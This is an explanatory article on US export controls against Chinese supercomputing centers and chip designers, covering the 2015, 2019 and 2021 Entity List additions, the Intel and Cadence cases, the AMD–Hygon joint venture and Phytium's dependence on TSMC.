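# US export controls on Chinese supercomputing centers

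## How US export rules apply to Chinese supercomputers

The United States restricts the sale of American technology to the institutions that build and run China's largest supercomputers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these restrictions. It first restricted sales to a military university and three computing centers in February 2015, then added chip designers and more centers in 2019 and 2021. In October 2022, it extended the restrictions to technology for use in supercomputing in China, regardless of the buyer. China kept building very large machines during this time. As of December 2026, the fastest computer on the TOP500, the standard international ranking, is at a Chinese center that BIS restricted in 2021.

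The US restricts exports to Chinese supercomputing centers under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover commercial goods and "dual-use" goods, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. It has mainly used the EAR's Entity List, a public list of foreign organizations to which sellers may not send covered goods without a license.

### Measuring a supercomputer

A supercomputer is thousands of processors wired together to work on one problem. Engineers measure its speed in floating-point operations per second, roughly the number of additions and multiplications it can do each second. A petaflop is 10^15 operations per second and an exaflop is 10^18. Scientific simulation usually needs 64-bit arithmetic, called double precision (FP64), because rounding errors build up over a long calculation.

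Peak speed is a theoretical figure, calculated by multiplying the number of processor cores by the clock cycles per second and the operations each core can complete per cycle. A processor with 12 cores that runs at 2.2 billion cycles per second and completes 8 double-precision operations per core per cycle has a peak of about 211 billion operations per second. About 4,700 of these processors have a combined peak of one petaflop. Real programs run slower than the peak because processors spend part of their time waiting for data.

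Linpack speed, by contrast, is measured by running the machine. The Linpack benchmark (HPL) times a computer as it solves a large system of *n* linear equations in *n* unknowns. This takes about 2*n*³/3 operations, and the speed is that count divided by the running time. A computer that sustains one exaflop solves a system with ten million unknowns in about eleven minutes.

The TOP500 ranks computers by Linpack speed every June and November. It includes only machines whose owners submit a result, so a very fast computer can be missing. Tianhe-1A, the Chinese machine that took first place in November 2010, had a peak speed of 4.70 petaflops and a Linpack speed of 2.57 petaflops, or 55% of the peak.

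### Tianhe, Sunway and Sugon

China's best-known supercomputers belong to three lines. Most of them are in national supercomputing centers, state-backed institutions that let universities, government bodies and companies use their computers.

The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a military university in Changsha, builds the Tianhe supercomputers. Centers in Tianjin, Changsha and Guangzhou house them. Before 2015, the supercomputers got their speed mostly from American chips. Tianhe-1A, in Tianjin, combined 14,336 Intel processors with 7,168 Nvidia graphics processors, and Tianhe-2, in Guangzhou, ran on two kinds of Intel chip. NUDT supplied much of the other hardware, including the network that joins the processors.

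The Sunway line, from the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology in Wuxi, had moved to Chinese processors earlier. Sunway BlueLight, which the center in Jinan installed in 2011, ran on the Chinese-designed ShenWei chip. A second center, in Wuxi, later installed a much larger Sunway machine.

Sugon, formerly Dawning, grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and sells ordinary servers as well as supercomputers. Its Nebulae supercomputer, at the center in Shenzhen, used Intel processors and Nvidia graphics processors and ranked second on the TOP500 in June 2010. In 2015, a cut in American supply therefore threatened Tianhe and Sugon far more than Sunway.

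### Why supercomputers count as military goods

A computer that forecasts the weather can also serve a weapons program. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for the US Congress, lists nuclear and conventional weapons, encryption and battle management among the military uses of such computers. Large machines speed up codebreaking because an attacker can split the search for a key among many processors.

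The nuclear argument is the most developed, but it has limits. Designing a basic bomb doesn't require a supercomputer; the designers of the first atomic weapons used slide rules. Supercomputers help with later generations of weapons, such as warheads small enough for one missile to carry several. Few countries have the data and computer codes needed to simulate an explosion, which come partly from real tests. China does, having tested nuclear weapons between 1964 and 1996. McLoughlin and Fergusson explain that simulation can reduce or eliminate such a country's need for further tests and lets it hide its progress.

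How much a particular machine adds is harder to establish. The Defense Department relied on a 1998 study, which concluded that neither its researchers nor the government knew enough to judge which countries could put such computers to productive military use. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, describes this conclusion.

### Earlier controls by speed

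Before it turned to named buyers, the United States controlled computers by speed. An exporter worked out a machine's performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and needed a license if the figure passed the threshold for the country of destination. From 1996 the rules sorted countries into four tiers by risk, with China in the third alongside Russia, India and Pakistan. The main steps for China were these:

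| Year | License required above |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for all others |
| 2000 (August) | 28,000 MTOPS for any buyer |
| 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |

The threshold rose almost a thousandfold in ten years because ordinary computers kept exceeding it. By 2004, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, a new desktop machine reached 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least three times the level at which a Chinese military buyer had needed a license in 1996. The policy also had two conflicting aims, which GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) describes as keeping the most powerful systems from potential adversaries and keeping American manufacturers competitive where the risk was low.

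Clustering was a worse problem for the controls than the pace of the industry, because a buyer could lawfully import many small computers and link them. GAO found in 2000 that clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), two and a half times the limit then in force. It judged the system of controlling individual machines ineffective. However, officials at Los Alamos, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, pointed out that running such a cluster was harder than building it.

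The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, which is double-precision peak speed weighted by type of processor. The new unit was a better measure of a single machine, but GAO had already warned that none of the alternatives then under study would solve the problem of clustering. The EAR still includes speed limits on computers, but they do little against a builder like NUDT, which bought thousands of processors and assembled the supercomputer itself. A control on the buyer covers each of those processors regardless of its speed.

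### How an organization gets onto the Entity List

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first published the Entity List in February 1997 to warn exporters about organizations that might divert goods to nuclear, chemical, biological or missile programs. BIS (2008) later widened the grounds for listing and set out how a listed party can ask for removal.

The End-User Review Committee decides which organizations go on the Entity List. The Commerce Department chairs it, and the other members are the departments of State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The Bureau of Industry and Security sets out the committee's procedure in *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*. Any member department may propose a name, and the committee votes within 30 days unless all members agree to wait. Adding an entry takes a majority vote, but removing or modifying one must be unanimous, so a single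 department can keep a name on the list unless a higher body overrules it. A department that disagrees with a decision may appeal to two senior interagency bodies in turn, and then to the President. A listed organization may ask to be removed, but it cannot appeal the response under the EAR.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License requirements that apply to entities acting or at significant risk* sets out the test for listing. The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that an organization has been involved, is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Officials must be able to state the facts, so suspicion alone is not enough, but the standard is well below that of proof in a criminal court. The organization need not have broken any export rule, and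 its activities need not have involved American goods, according to the bureau's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated in November 2025).

The Bureau of Industry and Security usually adds organizations to the Entity List without warning. *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), the Bureau's notice that listed the first Chinese supercomputing centers, explains that an organization that knew in advance could speed up its purchases or set up new names and addresses.

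### What a listing requires

Each entry states which goods need a license and how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will judge applications. The broadest entries cover "all items subject to the EAR". BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines these as everything physically in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, and certain goods made abroad. Many are ordinary goods that do not appear on the Commerce Control List, the catalogue of sensitive items, and an exporter can normally send them to a Chinese business without a license. If an organization's entry covers all items, however, even an American-made keyboard needs a license. Exporters cannot use license exceptions, which are standing exemptions from the license requirement, unless the entry allows them. Openly published software and research mostly fall outside the EAR, so a listed center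 can still download them.

An application's chance of approval depends partly on the license review policy. Under case-by-case review, officials judge each proposed sale on its facts. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse the application unless the applicant gives them a reason to approve it. The FAQs describe the presumption of denial as the most common policy. The four Chinese institutions listed in 2015 received case-by-case review, so in principle an American company could still win approval to supply them.

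### One shipment through a distributor

Suppose an American company makes a server processor that an unlisted Chinese business could buy without a license. A listed center in Guangzhou orders a thousand of them through an unlisted distributor in Taiwan.

The processors are of US origin, so they stay subject to the EAR wherever they are shipped. The deal requires a license because the center is involved, even though the distributor has a clean record. This requirement applies whenever a listed organization is the purchaser, an intermediate consignee such as a forwarding agent, the ultimate consignee or the end-user.

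Who has to obtain the license depends on who is moving the goods, and on when the center enters the picture:

- If the manufacturer ships the processors to fill the center's order, it needs a license before they leave the United States.
- If the distributor bought them for stock and the center ordered later, the distributor needs a license before sending them from Taiwan to China. The EAR call this a reexport.
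- If the stock already sits in a warehouse in Shanghai, delivery to the center is an in-country transfer, and the company making it needs a license too.

The requirement would still apply if the center were only buying for an unlisted university. A shipment already under way when the listing took effect might be exempt, since the Bureau of Industry and Security let goods already aboard a carrier on the day of the 2015 listing continue to their destination under the old terms.

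These rules work only if sellers find out where their goods are going. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that in 1997 a Hong Kong distributor for the American company Sun Microsystems allegedly sold a computer without a license to a weapons research institute in Changsha run by the Chinese army. The computer went back to the United States that November. BIS now advises exporters to check every party to a sale against the list and treats an address shared with a listed organization as a warning sign.

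Subsidiaries are a weak point in the export controls because a legally separate company does not inherit its parent's listing, although it breaks the rules if it acts as a front. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended listings to companies at least half owned by listed organizations, but it suspended the change that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the change suspended through January 10, 2027.

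### Chips made outside the United States

A chip that has never been in the United States can also come under these rules, for example because of its American content. For sales to China, a foreign-made product generally becomes subject to the EAR when controlled US parts make up more than 25% of its value. A circuit board worth $1,000 is covered if it carries $300 of controlled American chips, but not if it carries $200. The rule is stricter for finished computers. Above a set speed, a foreign-made computer bound for China is covered if it contains any amount of certain American semiconductors.

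The foreign direct product rule can make a foreign-made item subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) because of how it was made. Even if a processor designed by a Chinese company and made in a Taiwanese factory contains no American parts, the Bureau of Industry and Security can claim jurisdiction if the chip, or essential production or testing equipment in the factory, is the "direct product" of specified US technology or software. The chip must also be headed for a destination, buyer or use named in the particular version of the rule, and the seller must know this. An item subject to the EAR needs a license only if another provision requires one.

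The United States adopted the first foreign direct product rule in 1959, and for sixty years it applied mainly to military products and satellites. Since 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has written much broader versions, including one for organizations whose Entity List entries carry a particular footnote and another for supercomputers in China. For a Chinese chip designer that depends on a factory abroad, the footnote can matter more than the listing, because an ordinary entry requires a license for American parts and design software but may still let the foreign factory deliver the finished chips.

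## The 2015 listing and the Intel processors for Tianhe-2

On February 18, 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added four Chinese institutions to the Entity List: the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which builds the Tianhe supercomputers, and the national supercomputing centers in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. It also added seven people and businesses in Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates that BIS linked to the Haqqani Network, an armed group.

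BIS justified the Chinese entries by saying that NUDT had used "U.S.-origin multicores, boards, and (co)processors" to produce Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, and that the two machines were "believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities." It published no evidence for this and did not accuse the four institutions of breaking export rules. When BIS revised NUDT's entry in 2019, it referred to nuclear explosive simulation and military simulation, which more accurately describes what a computer can do.

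The license requirement covered all items subject to the EAR, with no license exceptions. BIS set a policy of case-by-case review for the four Chinese institutions, which was milder than the presumption of denial it set for the seven other new entries. Even so, when Intel applied for a license around this time, the government refused it.

### The refusal to Intel

Tianhe-2 used two kinds of Intel chip. The Xeons, which are general-purpose server processors, ran the operating system and distributed the work. The Xeon Phis, which are accelerators with many simple cores, did the heavy arithmetic and provided most of the machine's speed.

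In August 2014, six months before the listing, the Commerce Department informed Intel that it needed a license to ship Xeon and Xeon Phi chips for certain supercomputer projects. Intel's customer was Inspur, a Chinese server maker that was not among the four listed institutions. Intel applied for a license, and the department refused. This account comes from an Intel statement in The Register's *US govt bans Intel from selling chips to China's supercomputer boffins* (2015), which gives no date for the refusal. Intel had itself told the authorities about its part in the upgrade, according to MyJoyOnline's *Intel hit by supercomputer chip ban*.

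Few people seem to have noticed the February listing at first. On April 8, members of a mailing list for builders of computer clusters were still trying to confirm it. *US bans Intel Xeon exports to China's Supercomputer centers* (Samuel, 2015), a post by one member, pointed the others to the official notice. Intel confirmed the refusal to reporters within two days.

Some press reports conflated the two decisions. MyJoyOnline described the February notice as the refusal of Intel's application, but BIS did not mention Intel or any application in it. The August requirement, as Intel described it, concerned Intel's own chips for particular projects, while the February listing applied to every seller, including Nvidia, the other chip supplier for Tianhe-1A.

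### The upgrade that NUDT had planned

Tianhe-2 had a peak speed of 54.9 petaflops and a Linpack speed of 33.9, and had led the TOP500 since June 2013. NUDT reportedly planned to roughly double the peak during 2015, but accounts differ on which chips it meant to use. TOP500's *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel With a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China* (2015), relaying a story from the website VR World, put the target at 110 petaflops, with more of the same Intel parts. The Next Platform, a trade publication that covered a talk by NUDT that summer, reported that the university had wanted Knights Landing, the next generation of Xeon Phi, which would have added 45 petaflops in time for the November 2015 TOP500 list.

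Either version would have given a peak of 100 to 110 petaflops. If the upgraded machine had kept Tianhe-2's ratio of Linpack to peak speed, about 62%, it would have reached 62 to 68 petaflops on Linpack.

Intel lost a profitable order as well. The VR World story claimed that Intel had sold the original chips at a discount of nearly 70% and expected to make a substantial profit only on the second order.

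### Matrix-2000 and Tianhe-2A

NUDT replaced the Xeon Phi with its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000. Yutong Lu, who directed the Guangzhou center, presented the plan at a conference in Frankfurt in July 2015, when NUDT hoped to install the new chips in 2016. Lu later became chief designer of LineShine, the leading machine on the TOP500 in 2026.

It missed that date. In September 2017 Jack Dongarra, a computer scientist at the University of Tennessee and a compiler of the TOP500, attended a meeting in Guangzhou where NUDT described the upgraded machine, Tianhe-2A. HPCwire's *China's Tianhe-2A Will Use Proprietary Accelerator, Boast 94 Petaflops Peak* (2017) quotes his report. The upgrade was then about a quarter complete, and NUDT expected to finish by November. A copy of the November 2017 TOP500 list posted by IIT Guwahati (2017) still shows the old Tianhe-2 at 33.9 petaflops. Tianhe-2A appeared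 on the list in 2018 with a Linpack speed of 61.4 petaflops, more than two years after the target date for the Intel version.

The peak speed follows from the parts. A Matrix-2000 has 128 cores that run at 1.2 billion cycles per second, and each core completes 16 double-precision operations per cycle, which makes about 2.46 teraflops (trillion operations per second) per chip. Tianhe-2A has 17,792 nodes with two Matrix-2000s and two Xeons in each:

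- 35,584 Matrix-2000s at 2.46 teraflops give 87.5 petaflops.
- 35,584 Xeons at 0.21 teraflops give 7.5 petaflops.

The total is the 95 petaflops that Dongarra reported. The TOP500 later showed a slightly higher peak of 100.7.

Intel's share of peak performance fell to about 8%, but Intel processors still managed the work on every node. The upgraded machine, Tianhe-2A, had more nodes than the 16,000 in Tianhe-2, so NUDT needed about 3,600 more Xeons of the same model. It is unclear whether these were spares from before the ban or later purchases.

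The Matrix-2000 was more than twice as fast as the Xeon Phi it replaced, and Dongarra judged it about level with Knights Landing. Tianhe-2A was also much more energy-efficient, performing about 3.3 billion operations per second per watt on Linpack, compared with 1.9 billion for Tianhe-2. However, NUDT used ordinary server memory instead of the fast stacked memory that Lu had announced in 2015. It also had to write a new operating system and programming tools for the chip, and users had to adapt programs they had tuned for Intel's accelerator. NUDT told Dongarra that a Chinese factory had made the Matrix-2000 but would not disclose the manufacturing process.

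### Sunway TaihuLight

By then another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight at the national supercomputing center in Wuxi, had taken first place on the TOP500. It entered the list at the top in June 2016 and stayed there for two years. It has no Intel or Nvidia processors. Each of its 40,960 nodes has a single Chinese chip, the SW26010, with 260 cores and a peak of about 3 teraflops.

| Machine | Chip that does most of the arithmetic | Peak (petaflops) | Linpack (petaflops) |
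|---|---|---|---|
| Tianhe-2 (2013) | Intel Xeon Phi | 54.9 | 33.9 |
| Planned Tianhe-2 upgrade (2015) | Intel Xeon Phi | 100–110 | never built |
| Sunway TaihuLight (2016) | SW26010 | 125.4 | 93.0 |
| Tianhe-2A (2018) | Matrix-2000 | 100.7 | 61.4 |

TaihuLight's weakness was memory. It had 1.3 petabytes, less than the Japanese K computer, which was about a tenth as fast. A second benchmark, HPCG, exposes this weakness because it requires moving far more data than Linpack does. TaihuLight reached only 0.37 petaflops on HPCG, or 0.3% of its peak, according to a table in Dongarra's *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026). Frontier, a much later American machine, reaches 0.7%. Still, three simulation programs that ran on TaihuLight were finalists for the 2016 Gordon Bell Prize, the main award for scientific supercomputing, and two of them sustained 30 to 40 petaflops.

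### Did the refusal push China into making its own chips?

Many observers thought the ban encouraged China to develop its own processors. In April 2015 The Register predicted "blowback", arguing that the ban would lead the Chinese government to spend more on a processor industry to rival Intel's. Feldman (2016), in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, wrote that the embargo had led to a more concerted effort to make such chips domestically. The Next Platform's *China Arms Upgraded Tianhe-2A Hybrid Supercomputer* (2017) said outright that the Matrix-2000 existed because the United States had stopped shipments of the Xeon Phi.

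The dates rule this out for TaihuLight. The ShenWei processor in Sunway BlueLight was already the third generation in 2011, and the SW26010 is a later member of that family, more than twenty times as fast. Feldman himself thought the embargo probably did not affect TaihuLight's schedule, because it was always going to use ShenWei chips.

NUDT is a harder case because its work on the chip seems to have begun before the Commerce Department's notice to Intel. Lu said in 2015 that the university had been working for years on digital signal processors, the type of chip from which it derived the Matrix-2000. She also presented a detailed design, with target speeds and power consumption, only eleven months after the notice, which is quick for a chip designed from scratch. The supercomputing researcher Satoshi Matsuoka, whose posts from the 2017 meeting appear in insideHPC's *China Upgrading Milky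 Way 2 Supercomputer to 95 Petaflops* (2017), put the time from design to finished board at more than two years. Court papers published in 2025 also show that a chip-design center tied to NUDT had been buying American design tools since 2002.

The chip that NUDT delivered had different memory, and apparently different cores, from the one Lu had described. Dongarra wrote that most of what was on Lu's 2015 slide had become reality, but he also counted about two years of design and implementation after the embargo. Most likely, NUDT had a research program that could produce an accelerator, and the refusal turned that program into the supplier for a flagship machine. Without the refusal, Tianhe-2 would have received Intel's chips, and the Matrix-2000 might have stayed in the laboratory or arrived later in another computer.

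The claim that the refusal increased Chinese spending on processors in general is plausible but unproven. Neither The Register nor Feldman gave spending figures from before and after the refusal, and the government was already investing heavily.

The refusal clearly delayed NUDT's upgrade, leaving the Guangzhou center without roughly 30 petaflops of additional Linpack speed for more than two years. The center kept the original Tianhe-2 and could still use it for whatever work BIS believed it was doing. China's place in the rankings did not suffer. Tianhe-2 held first place without the upgrade until June 2016, and TaihuLight would have overtaken even the upgraded machine.

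### The Cadence case

For five years after the listing, NUDT, which designs its own processors, continued to get design tools from Cadence Design Systems, an American company based in San Jose, California. Cadence sells software for laying out and checking chips, hardware that imitates a chip before a factory makes it, and ready-made circuit designs that customers can build into their own. In July 2025, Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls.

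Cadence's Chinese subsidiary made 56 unlawful exports between September 2015 and September 2020, with a total value of $45.3 million. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems*, they consisted of:

- ten sales of hardware, worth $22.0 million
- seven sales of circuit designs, worth $10.8 million
- twenty-two loans of hardware, worth $9.9 million
- seventeen sales of software, worth $2.6 million

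Most of these goods were only lightly controlled, and an unlisted Chinese company could generally have bought them without a license, so the listing was the only real barrier to buying them.

The nominal customer was the Central South CAD Center (CSCC). Cadence's records listed its address as 54 Beiya Road in Changsha, which does not exist, but 54 Deya Road is on the NUDT campus. Cadence's technicians installed equipment there, and one of them described it as a "military based campus". By 2019 the sales team was promising support for a 7-nanometer project, then an advanced manufacturing process. The sales therefore helped NUDT with chips beyond the Matrix-2000, though neither BIS nor the prosecutors named the processors.

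Cadence's staff in China knew that CSCC was connected to NUDT. Three months after the listing, the head of sales there told colleagues to write "CSCC" in English and to use NUDT's name only in Chinese characters, according to the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025). In January 2016, a sales executive wrote to an NUDT professor that future projects could continue under CSCC's name or any other. Commissions that may have come from CSCC made up almost half of that executive's pay in 2020. Some staff hid the connection from Cadence's compliance office, which had only one export control officer for the whole company until 2019.

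Managers outside China also had strong hints. In June 2017, the Asia Pacific vice president told a superior that CSCC was "the design arm" of the maker of Tianhe. The superior replied, "Cool. We can meet their needs."

Cadence's compliance staff discovered the link in mid-2020, when new rules on military customers led them to review the company's Chinese accounts. They found no public record of CSCC. Cadence ended the relationship that September but agreed to move CSCC's contracts to Phytium, a chip designer that shared staff with both CSCC and NUDT. It transferred software and circuit designs to Phytium until February 2021, when BIS subpoenaed Cadence. It stopped dealing with Phytium on March 31, about a week before BIS listed that company as well.

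In the plea agreement, Cadence admitted that it had acted knowingly and willfully through its subsidiary. The Justice Department set criminal penalties of $117.8 million, consisting of a fine and the forfeiture of the $45.3 million, and BIS set a civil penalty of $95.3 million. Each agency credited part of what Cadence owed the other, so the company owed about $140.6 million in total, roughly three times the value of the exports. The agreement also included three years of probation.

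Cadence may not have been the only American company to do business with CSCC. In October 2020 the head of CSCC complained to a Cadence executive about the suspension and listed other American companies that were still doing business with the center. BIS added CSCC to the Entity List as an alias of NUDT in June 2022, more than seven years after it had listed the university.

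## The 2019 and 2021 listings of chip designers and more centers

The 2015 listing covered only one of China's three supercomputer lines, Tianhe. On June 24, 2019, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the Entity List to the other two by adding Sugon and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which builds the Sunway machines. It also added three companies through which Sugon was producing processors under license from the American chipmaker AMD. In April 2021, BIS added three chip designers and four more national supercomputing centers.

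### The June 2019 rule

In *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described Sugon, Jiangnan and NUDT as the three institutions leading China's work on exascale computers, which can perform at least one exaflop. BIS added Sugon because the company had publicly acknowledged military uses and military customers for its computers. It added Jiangnan because it belonged to a research institute of the Chinese army's General Staff and had a mission to support military modernization. BIS considered the other three companies a significant risk because of their ownership ties to Sugon, and did not accuse them of any particular conduct.

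All five need a license for every item subject to the EAR. No license exceptions apply, and applications face a presumption of denial. Sugon was the most exposed. It had built 10 of China's 20 fastest supercomputers and was developing more with AMD, Nvidia and Intel parts, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Will Add AMD's China Joint Venture to Entity List*. Jiangnan was less exposed because it already relied on Chinese processors.

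The same rule revised NUDT's entry. BIS had found that the university was buying goods as "Hunan Guofang Keji University" at four unlisted addresses, three of them on Deya Road in Changsha. The alias is mostly the university's Chinese name in Latin letters, but an exporter who searched the list only for the English name would have missed it.

BIS described this revision as adding one alias and four locations. The new entry also changed NUDT's license review policy from case-by-case to a presumption of denial, which BIS did not mention in its explanation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 744* (2020), a copy of the list from March 2020, confirms the date of the change, because it cites only the 2015 and June 2019 rules for NUDT. The centers in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin still had case-by-case review at that point. Under these policies, an American company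 had a better chance of getting a license to supply a center that housed a Tianhe machine than to supply the university that built it.

### AMD's joint venture with Higon

AMD and Intel design most of the world's x86 processors, the family of chips that most server software is written for. In 2016 AMD agreed to license x86 designs to a Chinese partner, Tianjin Haiguang Advanced Technology Investment (THATIC), for $293 million plus royalties (Tom's Hardware, *AMD Not Conducting Further Technology Transfers of x86 IP to China JV*, 2019). THATIC appears on the Entity List as Higon, a name easily confused with Hygon, the chip designer THATIC controlled.

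| Company | Main owners | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Higon (THATIC) | Sugon, with a majority | AMD's Chinese partner |
| Chengdu Haiguang Microelectronics (HMC) | AMD 51%, Higon 49% | Held the licensed technology and arranged production |
| Chengdu Haiguang Integrated Circuit (Hygon) | Higon 70%, AMD 30% | Designed and sold the processors |

The partners needed two companies because AMD's right to make x86 chips depends partly on an agreement with Intel, which limits AMD's freedom to share the technology. AMD therefore put the technology into HMC, in which it held a majority stake. HMC licensed the design to Hygon, which adapted it for Chinese customers. HMC then had a factory make the chips and sold them to Hygon, which resold them as Dhyana. TechNode (2019) reports that, according to the Commerce Department, Sugon put Dhyana processors into supercomputers that the Chinese military used.

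Within days of the listing, a public dispute began over whether AMD should have made the deal. The Wall Street Journal reported that Pentagon officials had tried to get AMD to submit it to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments for security risks, and that AMD had refused because it thought the committee had no authority over joint ventures. AMD replied that it had briefed the Defense and Commerce departments from 2015 onward and had heard no objections. It also said that the chips were slower than others already on sale and that Commerce had told it the technology was not restricted. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Fires Back at China Chip Accusations in Strongly Worded Statement* reprints the reply in full. TechNode reports that the Treasury, which had the final say in the committee's review, agreed that the deal was outside the committee's scope.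 On this evidence, the transfer was lawful when AMD made it.

After the listing, AMD restricted its trade with the listed companies and stopped technology transfers to them. Fortune (2019) described this as effectively the end of the joint venture. However, three weeks before the listing, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, had already confirmed that the venture would get nothing beyond the first generation of Zen, the design behind AMD's 2017 server chips.

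AMD's accounts suggest that the main transfer was nearly complete by then. The company recorded licensing revenue from the venture of $88 million in 2016, $52 million in 2017, $86 million in 2018 and $60 million in the first three months of 2019. The total of $286 million is close to the full $293 million fee.

The Chinese partners kept the design and what their engineers had learned from it. American technology stays subject to the EAR inside China, so one listed company needs a license to pass it to another, but BIS has few ways to detect such a transfer. Hygon released further generations of x86 server processors and sold shares on the Shanghai stock exchange in 2022. Its engineers had to improve a 2017 design without AMD's help, while AMD moved on to Zen 2 and its successors. The listing probably slowed Hygon, but it came too late to keep x86 technology out of Chinese supercomputers.

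### The April 2021 rule

The second round of listings took effect on April 8, 2021. It covered four centers that BIS had left out in 2015 and the chip designers behind the Tianhe and Sunway supercomputer lines.

| New entry | Connection to supercomputing |
|---|---|
| Tianjin Phytium Information Technology | Processors for Tianhe machines |
| Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center | ShenWei processors for Sunway machines |
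| Sunway Microelectronics, Chengdu | Processors from the same ShenWei family |
| Center in Jinan | Sunway BlueLight |
| Center in Wuxi | Sunway TaihuLight |
| Center in Shenzhen | Sugon's Nebulae |
| Center in Zhengzhou | A newer Sugon machine |

The license requirement and the presumption of denial were the same as in 2019, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave less detail about its reasons. In *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021), it used the same explanation for all seven entities, that they had bought American goods for activities that supported the Chinese military, its modernization "and/or" programs to build weapons of mass destruction. Because of the "and/or", a reader cannot tell, for example, which of these activities BIS attributed to the Jinan center and which to Phytium.

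In the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021), Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, named nuclear and hypersonic weapons as examples of systems that depend on supercomputing. A Chinese spokesman replied the next day that American "containment and suppression" could not hold back China's scientific progress, Rappler reported.

The Shenzhen entry lists "Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center" as an alias. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) gives the same name for the builder of LineShine.

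### Phytium and TSMC

Phytium depended on foreign companies at two stages. It designed processors in China with American software, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made them.

In the week of the listing, The Washington Post reported that Phytium chips powered a supercomputer at the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center, a military-run institute in Mianyang. Researchers there simulated the heat and drag on hypersonic vehicles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. The Post named the American companies Cadence and Synopsys as Phytium's suppliers of design software. Cadence confirmed in its 2025 plea agreement that it had supplied Phytium.

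The listing applied directly to design tools from Cadence and Synopsys because the tools are American products. Each company now needed a license to send Phytium a new version.

The finished chips were a different matter, because a processor made in Taiwan to a Chinese design is not of US origin. It could still have become subject to the EAR in two ways:

- **American content.** Design software does not count toward the 25% threshold merely because an engineer used it to draw the circuits.
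- **The foreign direct product rule.** The broad version that BIS wrote in 2020 to stop TSMC and others from making chips for the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei required a footnote that Phytium's entry lacked. An older version covered chips for any buyer in China, but only types controlled for national security reasons, which ordinary server processors generally were not.

TSMC could therefore probably have kept supplying Phytium without breaking American law, but the South China Morning Post reported within days that TSMC had suspended new orders from the company. TSMC had good reason to be cautious because it relied on American manufacturing equipment and customers, and it had already seen BIS write a special rule to cut off Huawei.

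BIS made the restriction mandatory in October 2022, when it added a new footnote 4 to Phytium's entry. BIS explains that for companies with that footnote, "items subject to the EAR" includes certain foreign-made products. In the eighteen months between Phytium's listing and the new footnote, probably only TSMC's own caution kept it from making more of Phytium's chips.

### Nettrix and the limits of naming companies

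A listing applies to a named organization, and its staff can leave and start another. In 2024 The New York Times reported that former Sugon executives had set up a server maker, Nettrix, soon after the 2019 listing. Nettrix became one of China's largest makers of servers for artificial intelligence and worked with Nvidia, Intel and Microsoft. This did not necessarily break the rules, because Nettrix was not on the list.

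BIS added Nettrix in March 2025, more than five years after Sugon. In the same round it listed several subsidiaries of Inspur, the server maker that had ordered the Intel chips for the Tianhe-2 upgrade. BIS had listed the parent company, Inspur Group, two years earlier, but that listing did not automatically cover its subsidiaries.

The September 2025 rule on companies at least half owned by listed organizations was meant to close this second gap. In AMD's old joint venture, Higon owned 70% of Hygon, so under this rule Higon's listing would have covered Hygon automatically. BIS would still have had to list HMC by name, because Higon owned only 49% of it.

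Such a rule is harder to apply to Nettrix. If former employees start a company with money from unlisted investors, their old employer owns none of it. The rule would cover a company like Nettrix only if Sugon or other listed organizations owned at least half of its shares, no matter how many of its managers came from Sugon.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the 50% Affiliates Rule after only about six weeks. When it extended the suspension in November 2026, it also put off considering the public comments it had received. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the extension to the US-China trade truce. As of December 2026, an unlisted subsidiary of a listed Chinese company can still buy ordinary American goods for itself without a license.

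### Why China's fastest machines left the TOP500

While BIS was adding names to the Entity List, China stopped reporting its best supercomputers. Accounts date this to between 2019 and 2023, partly because they describe different events.

China's flagship supercomputers were the first of its machines to disappear from the TOP500. Tianhe-2A, which entered the list in 2018, was the last new Chinese machine near the top until LineShine appeared in June 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* dates the withdrawal to about 2021, after the US listed Sugon and the Wuxi center. By then China had machines that would have led the ranking, so it was clearly choosing to keep them off the list.

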